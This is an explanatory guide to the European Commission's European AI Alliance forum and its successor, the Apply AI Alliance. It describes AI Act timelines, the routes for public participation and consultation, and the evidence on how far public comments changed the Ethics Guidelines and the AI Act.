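# The European AI Alliance as a way into EU AI policy

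## What the European AI Alliance was and what replaced it

The European AI Alliance was an open online forum and event series on AI policy that the European Commission ran from June 2018 to October 2025. Anyone could join for free and post comments or papers for officials and other members to read. The Commission launched it together with the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel of 52 appointed advisers, and kept it running for five years after the panel finished its work. The Alliance's successor, the Apply AI Alliance, runs on the same Commission website, Futurium, and is also open to everyone, but has the narrower purpose of helping European industry and public bodies use AI.

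Both forums are advisory. How much a comment there can matter depends on who decides EU policy on AI, and at what stage.

### Who writes and enforces EU AI law

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend the proposal and must agree on one text before it becomes law. The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021. It entered into force more than three years later, on 1 August 2024, according to *The European AI Alliance*, the Commission's web page about the forum.

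The process can go faster. The Commission proposed an amendment to the Act in November 2025, and Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on it in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and was the first substantive change to the Act. That is about eight months from proposal to law, which leaves outsiders little time to comment.

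The Act sets rules according to risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring, and puts duties on "high-risk" uses such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit, as set out in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

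The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the 2026 amendment into account.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; duties on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the bans, the transparency rules and the rules for general-purpose models |
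| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (postponed) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products (postponed) |

Before the amendment, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied from August 2026. The dates for general-purpose models did not move.

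Once a law is in force, the Commission still has much to settle. For example, it has published guidelines on what counts as an AI system and how to interpret the bans. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most other AI systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can now demand information from a provider, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, ask a provider to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Officials intend to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the companies and use these powers where the talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.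 The dialogues are between officials and providers and do not include an open forum.

### How the forum began

The European Commission first described the Alliance on 9 March 2018, while it was still working out what it wanted from an AI policy. Its *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presented the Alliance as a forum for "broad and open discussion" of AI and its effects on the economy and society. Businesses, academics, consumer organisations and trade unions would take part, and anyone interested could sign up through an online platform.

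In its AI strategy of 25 April 2018, the European Commission committed to setting up the Alliance by July. The Alliance was to develop draft ethics guidelines for AI by the end of the year and to encourage private investment and the development and use of AI. Promoting AI was therefore part of the plan from the start, and not only a purpose of the forum that replaced the Alliance.

The Alliance opened on 14 June 2018, the day the Commission appointed the expert group. Nearly 500 people had applied for the group's 52 places, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). In early 2019, 23 members came from industry, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, according to Charlotte Stix's survey of EU AI policy (2021). The experts had to write two main documents, the non-binding Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy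 AI and a set of policy and investment recommendations. The Commission promised that Alliance members' input "will be included in the Group's recommendations" and that the draft guidelines would go to them for consultation.

At the expert group's first meeting, on 27 June 2018, an official reported that the platform already had one thousand members, according to the European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018). The last figure the Commission published appears to be "over 4000 members", on a page about the expert group last updated in May 2025. That number is probably several years older, because the page still describes EU legislation on AI as "upcoming", which suggests that the text predates the Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. The size of the forum when it closed is therefore unclear. Registrations are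 also a poor guide to activity, since a person could sign up and never post.

Stix called the Alliance a leading attempt at a dialogue across European society, but warned that the number of members might make the platform hard to manage, "dilute reasonable voices" and reduce its impact. Although four thousand people is very few for a public website, it is a lot for a discussion in which each contributor hopes that a policymaker will read their post.

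### Who steered whom

The Commission has given opposite accounts of which body was meant to steer the other, the Alliance or the expert group. Under its original mandate, the group "shall steer the AI Alliance's work", gather participants' views and reflect them in its own analysis and reports. The Commission entered this mandate in its register of expert groups, and EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces it. Later, in an April 2025 version of its page about the Alliance, the Commission described the forum as "initially created to steer the work of" the expert group.

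The two versions give power to different people. If the experts steered the forum, 52 appointees chose the topics, read the contributions and decided what to keep. Members had a right to speak, and the group had a duty to "reflect" their views but plenty of room to judge which ones, and how. If the forum steered the experts, people who had signed up set the direction for a panel that the Commission had picked through a competition. The experts would then have needed a good reason to depart from what members wanted, and the members would have needed some way of reaching a common position, such as a vote.

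The first version is much better supported. It appears in the mandate and the March 2018 call, which both predate the forum, and Stix described the relationship the same way in early 2019. It also fits the minutes of the group's first meeting, where Commission staff asked the experts to drive communication on the platform, encouraged them to blog about their work, and presented the forum's members as an "important audience" and a source of input and feedback. Nothing in the mandate allowed the forum to instruct the group. The later wording comes from a page that also invites people to register, and whoever wrote it may have used "steer" loosely to mean "inform".

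The forum was a consultation channel. Ordinary members did not direct the EU's AI advisers, though the Commission's later page could give newcomers that impression. The forum still had some value because it had an unusually clear recipient and came with a written duty to gather and reflect members' views, which most online comment sections lack.

### After the experts left

For its first two years, the Alliance had a clear recipient for its input, the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group presented its main results in June 2019 and received a one-year extension. Its mandate ended in July 2020 with two last documents, one of them a self-assessment checklist for AI developers. Afterwards, Alliance members shared examples of good practice, the Commission promoted the checklist through the platform, and the yearly assemblies continued.

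When the group's mandate lapsed, so did the only written duty to collect members' views and carry them into official advice. The Commission named no successor to that role in its later descriptions of the forum. Officials could read the posts, and some presumably did, but no rule obliged them to respond. The Commission proposed the AI Act nine months after the group dissolved, so the Alliance had no formal intermediary during the three years in which Parliament and Council negotiated the text. This makes any influence the forum had on the law harder to trace.

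The forum ended with the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (8 October 2025), a plan to speed up the use of AI in industry and the public sector. As part of the plan, the Commission created the Apply AI Alliance, which it described in *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies* as the "central point of contact" for the AI community.

The old Alliance was for discussing "all aspects" of AI, while the new one is for AI policy "in strategic EU sectors", in the European Commission's words. *The Apply AI Alliance*, on the EU's data portal (data.europa.eu), describes the new forum as a continuation of the old one with an expanded focus that now includes policy implementation and real-world use cases. The focus may have expanded in practical detail, but the range of subjects seems to have narrowed. Concerns about losing control of advanced models were squarely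 within the old brief, but anyone raising them in the new forum has to fit them into a structure built around the uptake of AI in particular industries. The Commission does still post news about the AI Act there.

Membership has changed less, at least on the surface, because any individual or organisation can still join. But the new forum also has a list of organisations, the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Catalogue*, which the Commission calls its "phonebook". Only organisations based in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may be listed, and they must be listed to take part in the Commission's sector workshops. Students and independent researchers can therefore post on the forum but cannot join the list.

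The new forum connects to policy through its workshops. The Commission plans to hold them every year to collect examples of AI in use, obstacles that organisations face and possible policy measures, and to use the results in policymaking. The AI Office also plans annual gatherings and sectoral boards that will monitor the strategy's progress, according to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025). The Commission planned to set up an AI Observatory in the second quarter of 2026 to track AI's impact and inform later policy, including a proposed target for AI investment. The AI Board, where the member states discuss AI, is to receive regular updates on the forum's activities.

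On paper, this is a firmer link than the old Alliance had at any time after July 2020. But it is for organisations, and it mostly deals with how to get AI adopted. Individual members are in roughly the same position as in 2021. They can post, but no one is formally required to take their posts further.

### The argument over "AI first"

The strategy that the new forum serves is disputed. It calls for an "AI first policy", under which organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions.

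In the opening lines of its *Apply AI* strategy, the European Commission argues that AI is advancing at an unprecedented pace, that its capabilities promise to reshape whole industries and the public sector, and that developing and adopting it gives the EU a "unique window of opportunity". If that is right, the EU loses something by waiting. The strategy also includes support for computing facilities, testing sites and an AI-ready workforce, which the Commission presents as ways to increase the EU's technological sovereignty. The forum's role is to keep all this "grounded in real-world needs".

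Virginia Dignum (2026), in *Apply AI*, published in October, called this the wrong starting point. Dignum studies responsible AI and helped to write the earlier European approach as a member of the 2018 expert group. She argues that a sound decision begins with the problem and the people it affects, and that people should ask whether AI is the right means before they discuss how to build or regulate it. In her view, a default in favour of AI shifts the burden of proof onto those who doubt it, when under European values it should fall on whoever deploys the system.

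Dignum cites two public scandals as evidence. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. In Australia, the "Robodebt" scheme used automated income averaging to pursue welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. Dignum also cites the draft agenda of the Commission's Apply AI summit in November 2026, which gave the AI Act, the workforce and safety one parallel session each, alongside energy, manufacturing and defence.

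The scandals are good evidence for asking first whether to automate. They are weaker evidence against the strategy as written, under which organisations should consider AI but need not adopt it. Dignum granted that it also mentions weighing benefits against risks. The point about the burden of proof is harder to answer, because if officials in a ministry routinely ask "why not AI?", those with doubts have to produce the evidence. The new forum could have a similar bias, because workshops meant to collect use cases and obstacles to uptake will tend to attract organisations that have already decided to use AI, and those that considered it and declined have little reason to attend.

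## How to join, post, attend events and answer consultations

A newcomer can join the forum and post, get their organisation onto the list for workshops, follow the Commission's public events, or answer a formal consultation. Answering a consultation doesn't require Alliance membership, and it is the only one of these routes that sends an individual's comments directly to the officials drafting a particular document.

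The times below are rough estimates for someone who is new to the subject but used to reading long documents.

| Activity | Who can do it | Who receives the input | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the Apply AI Alliance | Anyone | Futurium staff | 15–30 minutes, plus the wait for approval |
| Write a researched post | Any member | Other members, and any officials who look | 3–6 hours |
| Register in the Stakeholders' Catalogue | Organisations with headquarters in the EEA or Switzerland | Commission staff who plan workshops | 1–2 hours, plus internal approval |
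| Attend a sectoral workshop | Organisations that the Commission invites | Commission departments, then the AI Office | 1–2 working days with preparation |
| Follow a large event online | Usually anyone who registers | Speakers, if the organisers take questions | 2–8 hours |
| Comment on one part of a draft | Usually anyone | Officials responsible for the draft | 8–12 hours |
| Answer a long consultation in full | Usually anyone | Officials responsible for the draft | 20–40 hours |

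### Joining the forum

The Apply AI Alliance is one of the groups on Futurium, as the European AI Alliance was. Anyone can read the public posts. To post, a person needs an EU Login account, which works across many Commission websites, and then has to request membership of the group.

*Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) describes the form for joining the old Alliance. Applicants gave their country, said whether they were joining for themselves or for an organisation, and chose an interest to represent from a list that included industry, academia, NGOs and trade unions. The list had no entry for private citizens, so someone without an affiliation had to pick the closest option. Applicants could also explain why they wanted to join, but this was optional.

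Joining is easy, so membership is not a credential. Rugani says approval generally took no more than a few hours, though the European Commission warned that it could "take some time". The new Alliance is on the same website as the old one, so the steps are probably much the same. The Commission says people outside Europe can also join.

### What people post, and whether officials answer

According to the European Commission's *Welcome to the Community Exchange Platform*, members can share opinions, papers, videos and links in the posting area. They should tag each post by type (such as "study" or "recommendation"), topic and field. Staff may change the tags but will never edit the content.

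Readers use tags to search for posts. The Commission's suggested list includes "Trustworthy AI", "ai ethics" and "ai regulation", but has no tag for AI safety or general-purpose models. Members can add their own tags, and someone writing about frontier AI should probably use both a specific tag and "ai regulation".

The European Commission's list of recent posts gives an idea of what members publish on the platform. Ten posts from around November 2026 include an essay on the AI Act and its amendment, a French consortium's account of its new language models, and a comment on a bond manager's retreat from AI infrastructure debt. Another post advertises a US foundation's own fellowship, and one opens with a butcher near Antwerp whose fridges had warmed to 18 °C overnight. Only one of the ten has the AI Act in its title. Members seem to use the platform mostly for publishing and publicity, so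 a careful policy proposal can easily be overlooked among the announcements.

The clearest record of organisers answering members is the thread under the European Commission's *Join the first European AI Alliance Assembly* (2019), where Jola Dervishaj posted seven individual replies for the organisers in about an hour. Most were about registration or the programme. When one member made a suggestion about arts and culture, Dervishaj answered that the agenda was already more or less fixed, based on the topics members had discussed most over the past year. By the organisers' account, forum discussions influenced what the assembly covered, but none of the seven replies responded to a policy argument.

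Officials have no duty to answer posts. One user of the European Commission's general Futurium forum called the site's position "structurally ambiguous" and wrote that it was not purely a consultation tool, which seems right. Posting is still a free way to publish an argument at a stable link. Anyone who wants a particular official or researcher to read a post should send them the link.

Members can also advertise their own events, and the Commission announces its workshops there. Some posts from the old Alliance remain under the tag "AI alliance", so a newcomer can check what others have already argued.

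### Workshops for organisations

To list an organisation in the Stakeholders' Catalogue, a representative requests membership of a private Futurium group and writes a short post presenting the organisation. According to the European Commission, the representative also confirms that they can "potentially mobilise" the organisation when necessary. Companies, universities, consumer associations, civil society groups and religious communities are eligible.

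After that, Commission staff contact the organisations they want, so a listing does not guarantee an invitation. Listed organisations can also browse the Catalogue by sector and contact one another, which may be the more dependable benefit.

Each Commission department runs the workshops for its own sector, where participants might raise problems such as high costs, incompatible data or a lack of expertise. The departments pass this input to the AI Office, and together they work on possible policy measures, which officials present at the Office's annual gathering. An organisation that attends both a workshop and the gathering can compare the measures with what it asked for. Forum posts don't reliably get this much feedback, although officials decide whom to invite and which suggestions to take forward.

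Individuals can get in only through an organisation. For example, a student at a European university could check whether it has registered and offer to draft its input for a healthcare workshop. This does not help people whose organisation has its headquarters elsewhere, and the Brussels office of an American institute would not seem to qualify, because the Commission's rule is about headquarters. Non-Europeans can still join the forum, post, watch online events and answer most consultations.

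### From assemblies to a summit

The old Alliance held four assemblies, counting a 2021 conference in Slovenia that the Commission lists as the third. Connected Automated Driving's *The registration to the second European AI Alliance Assembly are open* (2020) gives the 2019 attendance figure below, and Rugani gives the 2021 figure. The 2026 figures are forecasts from the European Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*, published the day before the event.

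| Event | Public access | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| First assembly, Brussels, 26 June 2019 | In person, with priority for members and for people testing the Ethics Guidelines; live stream of plenaries | More than 500 |
| Second assembly, 9 October 2020 | Online | 1,400 or 1,900 |
| Third assembly, Slovenia, 14–15 September 2021 | Live stream | About 2,000 |
| Fourth assembly, Madrid, 16–17 November 2023 | In person or online | Unclear |
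| Apply AI Summit, Brussels, 17 November 2026 | In person; part of the programme online | Nearly 1,000 in person and 2,500 more online (expected) |

The European Commission has published two attendance figures for the 2020 event. The event's web page, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), reports "over 1400 viewers" following it live, while the official event report, which has the same title and year, reports 1,900 online participants from 52 countries. The smaller number may cover only the main live stream and the larger one everybody who joined any session, but the Commission does not explain the difference.

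Opportunities for the audience to contribute varied. In 2019, the Commission presented the workshop discussions as input to future policy, but only people in Brussels could join in. Dervishaj explained under the European Commission's *Programme of the European AI Alliance Assembly* (2019) that the organisers would stream only the plenaries and report back on the workshops.

The 2020 assembly took place six months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, and several of its seven workshops dealt with issues that the Act would have to settle, including biometric identification and technical standards for high-risk uses. In some workshops, viewers could question the panellists directly. They could also answer polls, and the organisers turned answers from the opening plenary into word clouds. A word cloud is close to worthless as policy input because it shows which words people typed most often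 but not why.

The Slovenian government opened the 2021 conference online to "all interested stakeholders worldwide" (GOV.SI, *Slovenia and EU on the path to the safe use of AI*, 2021). Because of pandemic restrictions, members of the public could register only for the stream, according to the European Commission's *High-Level Conference on AI*. The organisers planned blog posts and open discussions on the forum alongside the event.

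The 2023 Assembly in Madrid again offered in-person places, first come, first served, according to the European Commission's *4th European AI Alliance Assembly* (2023). In a parallel closed-door session that general attendees could not join, twelve governments from Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean agreed a declaration on AI cooperation, according to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023).

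The Apply AI Summit was probably bigger than any of the assemblies. It was about how AI can make European industry and public services more competitive, while the assemblies were largely about what EU policy on AI should be. In 2020, for example, assembly participants discussed the results of a public consultation. At the summit, the Commission planned to show "success stories made in Europe", according to its *European AI Innovation Month*, and to give an award to three start-ups. Tech.eu's preview, *Apply AI Summit brings Europe’s push for real-world AI adoption to Brussels* (2026), listed start-ups, industrial AI, skills, investment and infrastructure as the main themes.

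The summit would have been more useful than the earlier assemblies for finding customers, partners or a job in European AI, but less useful for questioning officials about the AI Act. Watching either kind of event online is a reasonable way to learn who the relevant officials are, but it is unlikely to change anything.

### How formal consultations work

The Commission consults the public at several stages. Early on, it may publish a short outline of a problem and the options it is considering, known as a call for evidence, which people answer in free text. It may also use a questionnaire to get answers it can compare. Once it has drafted a law, guideline or template, it can ask for comments on the wording.

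The Commission's 2021 better-regulation guidelines normally give people four weeks to answer a call for evidence, twelve weeks for a full public consultation and four weeks to comment on draft implementing rules. The AI Office often sets its own deadlines for consultations on guidelines and templates. Replies through Have Your Say, the Commission's general consultation website, are published there, and individuals can ask to remain anonymous. Many AI Act consultations instead use a separate online form called EUSurvey. Whether those replies are published depends on each consultation's terms, so respondents should read the privacy notice before including anything sensitive.

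The AI Act has led to many such consultations. In 2026, officials asked for comments on draft guidelines about when companies must tell people that they are dealing with AI, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes another draft, which sets out the procedure for the AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models and choose independent experts to help. These rules affect who gets to test the most capable models.

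Some calls are for specialists. The form in the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*, for a workshop on testing the most capable models, includes a page on the applicant's experience with risk evaluations. A newcomer without this experience would do better to comment on a draft.

The Commission also announces consultations on Futurium. One such notice, *Regulatory Sandboxes*, was about draft rules for testing AI systems under official supervision. For many people, these notices may be the best reason to follow the forum.

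Organisations often write replies together. O'Riordan set a timetable in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act high-risk AI guidelines* for a working group at the Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source software. Members had until 9 July 2026 to send first comments, a combined draft was due on 13 July, and the group planned to submit on 21 July, two days before the deadline. Volunteers could limit their comments to the parts that concerned them. Joining a group like this is a good first step for someone who does not yet feel able to write a whole reply, and more experienced people will see the text before officials do.

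### One reply from start to finish

On 16 November 2026, the Commission opened a consultation that suits newcomers. It concerns the fundamental rights impact assessment that certain organisations must complete before they use a high-risk AI system. These organisations are mainly public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. This requirement applies from 2 December 2027.

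The AI Office has drafted a template for these assessments with help from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. Once the template is final, the organisations will have to use it and report the results to a national authority, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Each question could therefore affect how thousands of offices think about harm, or whether they fill in the form without thinking about it.

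The notice contains two calls for different groups. Organisations that will have to carry out assessments could volunteer by 4 December to test the template on one of their own systems. Anyone else can comment on the draft through EUSurvey until 15 January 2027. The comment period is 60 days long but includes the Christmas holidays.

The three documents to read are the draft template, its explanatory notice and Article 27 of the AI Act, which together take about three hours. Under Article 27, an assessment must cover how and how often the organisation will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong. The template cannot add duties beyond those in the Act, so asking for a clearer question in the template is more likely to succeed than asking for a new duty, which will probably fail however sensible it is.

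**You can try the template on a realistic case in about three hours.** For example, a city office might want to use software to help decide who qualifies for housing support. You would fill in every answer as an official there would, and note each question that is unclear, repeats another, or needs information that only the software's developer has. A newcomer can do this as well as an expert, and perhaps better, because many of the template's users will also be new to it.

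**Comparing the draft with existing work takes about an hour.** ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, covers the same task in five phases and is mainly for public authorities. If the guide has a useful question that the draft lacks, the respondent can propose adding it and cite the guide.

**Writing a few specific comments takes two to three hours.** An official revising a draft needs to know which passage is wrong, why, and what to put there instead. Suppose the template requires the office to list the groups that the system may harm. A comment that AI is dangerous for vulnerable people gives the official nothing to change. A more useful comment would be that two testers produced different lists for the same system, and that the template should also require the office to explain how it identified the groups and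 whether it spoke to any of them. The respondent should describe the test honestly, including how small it was.

Three comments of this kind are probably more useful than ten pages on AI and human rights. They are also easier for an official to defend to colleagues, because each includes the proposed wording and the reason for the change.

**Submitting and keeping a copy (under an hour).** The respondent pastes the comments into the form, says who they are and what relevant experience they have, and saves the text. Some organisations publish their replies. The d.pia.lab (2025), a Brussels research group on privacy and impact assessments, published its answers to an earlier consultation on high-risk AI in the Commission's template. The Future of Life Institute, a US-based AI safety organisation, also published its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*.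 An individual can post a reply on Futurium, where it becomes a public writing sample.

In its notice, the Commission does not promise individual replies. When the final template comes out, respondents can compare it with the draft to see whether the passages they commented on have changed. A change would not show that their comment caused it, because others may have asked for the same thing.

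## How far contributions changed the Ethics Guidelines and the AI Act

There is good evidence that public comments led to some changes in the Ethics Guidelines. The evidence that they changed the AI Act is much weaker. There is almost none for the Act's rules on general-purpose models, because legislators added those rules after the main open consultation had closed.

### What changed in the Ethics Guidelines

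The expert group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and took comments through an online form on the Alliance's site until 1 February 2019. Rugani counts 506 contributions. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group at the Commission, points out in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that not all of them came from the forum's members. The share that came from outside is unknown.

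Some of the 506 contributions were also coordinated, so they do not represent 506 independent opinions. CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers, had nine experts write an official response, and a discussion in its wider community led to many individual submissions.

The table compares the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) with the final version, as Smuha and Rugani describe it. (AI HLEG is the expert group's official abbreviation.)

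| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensions between principles | A short passage, with "no set way" to resolve them | A separate section; if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form |
| "Do good" | One of five principles | No longer a principle, though well-being remains a goal |
| Environment | Something that "may be considered part of" avoiding harm | Part of a new requirement on societal and environmental well-being |
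| Law and ethics | Together in one component of trustworthy AI | Two separate components, "lawful" and "ethical" |
| Geographic scope | Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" | All AI used in Europe, wherever it was made |

The best evidence that comments changed the Guidelines concerns the section on tensions. Smuha writes that the experts added it because commenters asked what to do when principles conflict. The evidence is nearly as clear for the separation of law and ethics. Many commenters complained that the draft confused the two, and some suspected "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. In response, the experts set up a small legal task force to review the text.

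It is harder to tell whether comments led to the removal of the "do good" principle. Smuha lists it among the most controversial points within the expert group, so the experts might have dropped it without any outside comments. On the environment, commenters seem to have strengthened an idea already in the draft. The overall framework changed less than the table may suggest, since the final version kept many of the draft's core elements, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

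On the same day as the final Guidelines, the experts also published a summary of the main comments and how they had dealt with them. Respondents could check the Guidelines against this summary.

The last part of the Guidelines was an assessment list, a set of questions for organisations that build or use AI. The experts had hoped to try it on a few real cases before publishing it but ran out of time, so they proposed a public pilot. The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and more than 350 stakeholders took part. The Commission collected their feedback through an online survey, interviews and the Alliance.

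The resulting self-assessment checklist of July 2020 was more detailed than the pilot version, with more guidance on complying with the law and handling specific risks. Rugani says the improvement "largely happened thanks to" the Alliance. This probably overstates the Alliance's role, because the survey and interviews could have produced much of the useful feedback, and Rugani does not separate their results from forum posts.

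### The dispute over artificial general intelligence

The experts argued most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The draft had a subsection on "potential longer-term concerns" with three examples: AI that has conscious experiences, AI that forms moral judgments and acts on them, and AGI that improves itself without supervision.

The AI HLEG called these scenarios speculative and said their probability might be very low. But because the harm could be very high, it recommended keeping them in mind and investing in work to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote, it explained the concern that a self-improving AGI could build a more powerful successor, which could do the same, and that the values its original designers had put in might not survive.

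The subsection opened with a warning that it had been "highly controversial" and a specific request for comments on it. The group was undecided and had asked a specific question, so the public had about as good a chance of influencing the text as it ever gets. But according to Smuha, the commenters were as divided as the experts, so their comments did not clearly favor either side. The group kept arguing until the last hour of its last meeting before it adopted the Guidelines. By then most members accepted that long-term risks deserved attention, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks.

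The final Guidelines reduced the section to a short paragraph and a footnote. In the paragraph, the experts recommend keeping longer-term concerns in view and assessing them regularly. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* overstated the cut when it reported that the section had "disappeared completely", leaving only a hint in a footnote. The examples moved to the footnote, where the experts explain that some people consider AGI, artificial consciousness and similar developments long-term concerns, while many others find them unrealistic. The experts dropped the recommendation to invest in reducing the uncertainty and the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its designers' values.

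The evidence suggests that technology companies were not to blame for this. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Smuha also notes that opinions on AGI often did not divide along the lines between industry, academia and civil society.

People who worried about AGI had access to the group. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), was one of the 52 experts, and Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin also advised the group, according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*. According to Haggstrom (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström commented on the draft in January and later worked on text with Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the expert group, but the final version did not include what he wanted. If membership of the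 group and direct contact with a member were not enough, another comment on the forum would probably not have changed the outcome.

### Industry's weight in the expert group

Rugani views the Alliance favourably overall, arguing that the experts accepted many suggestions and that the consultation made them more ambitious. The second point comes from Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Renda was a member of the expert group and, like Smuha, knew the process well but was not a neutral judge of it.

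Critics argue that the group's membership mattered more than the comments it received. Klöver and Fanta count 26 industry representatives, including those from business associations, and four ethics specialists among the 52 experts. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) adds that at least nine of the academic and civil society experts were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties to large technology companies. Renda held a chair funded by Google, and Floridi's laboratory received money from Google and Microsoft. Both told EUobserver that the funding had not affected their independence.

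The best evidence of industry's influence concerns "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of proposing them. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens and automated identification by facial recognition. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in the document. The experts then described such uses as "critical concerns".

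Smuha's defence is that the group adopted its documents by consensus, so no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the rest. That is true, but a consensus rule also lets a large bloc keep things out, as Metzinger describes, so industry could still get a phrase removed from the Guidelines.

Metzinger also said that no non-negotiable principles were left in the text, which is not quite right. In the section on tensions, the experts wrote that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be weighed against other goals. The commenters who had asked for that section therefore helped restore a little of the protection the red lines were meant to give. Whatever influence industry had on the voluntary Guidelines, it did not keep red lines out of the law. In April 2021 the Commission proposed banning several uses of AI, including social scoring by public authorities.

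### From the White Paper to the 2021 proposal

The Commission's next large consultation was about legislation. From 19 February to 14 June 2020, anyone could comment on its White Paper, which set out options for regulating AI. The Commission counted 1,215 contributions. AENEAS's *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020) gives a total of more than 1,250. That total includes standalone position papers, which may explain the difference.

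| Type of respondent | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations | 160 | 13% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |

Rugani reports that 42% of respondents wanted a new regulatory framework and another 33% thought existing laws might need changes. Only 3% considered current legislation fully sufficient. While 43% agreed that new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI, 31% had doubts. For enforcement, 62% supported combining checks before and after a system reaches the market.

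Respondents were more divided on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: 28% supported a complete ban in public spaces, 29% wanted specific EU guidelines or legislation before anyone could use it there, and 20% wanted more conditions.

Much of this resembles the Commission's April 2021 proposal. The Commission chose a risk-based law with compulsory requirements for high-risk systems and checks before they reach the market. It also proposed to ban police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions. In the accompanying memorandum, it cited the consultation as evidence of general agreement that action was needed.

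The consultation did not cause the decision to legislate, because Ursula von der Leyen had promised a law on AI in 2019, before becoming Commission President. The Commission also wrote the questionnaire, so respondents who favoured rules for high-risk AI were endorsing an option that officials had offered them. Their answers made the plan easier to defend and may have affected its details. For example, the proposal was stricter on biometric identification than the White Paper, in which the Commission had only called for a debate about which uses might be justified.

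Alliance members may also have influenced the AI Act indirectly, through the Ethics Guidelines. According to the Commission, the requirements for high-risk systems derived from the Guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had piloted. This is the strongest argument for the members' influence, but it holds only if a comment changed the Guidelines, the change remained after the pilot, and officials considered it suitable for a law.

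The environmental requirement, one of the most visible additions to the Guidelines after the consultation, did not become binding for high-risk AI. EUobserver reports that the Commission used only five of the expert group's seven requirements in its proposal and explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act". Legislators later mentioned the Guidelines in the preamble to the final Act, but as voluntary principles.

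### The rules for general-purpose models came later

The 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission had designed it around particular uses of AI, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what customers will use it for.

The Council and Parliament added the missing rules on general-purpose AI. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI systems, leaving the details to a later Commission act. Parliament went further on 14 June 2023 and proposed duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others can adapt to many tasks. By then ChatGPT had made such models a major political subject. In December 2023 negotiators from the two institutions agreed on duties for all providers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models that pose "systemic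 risk".

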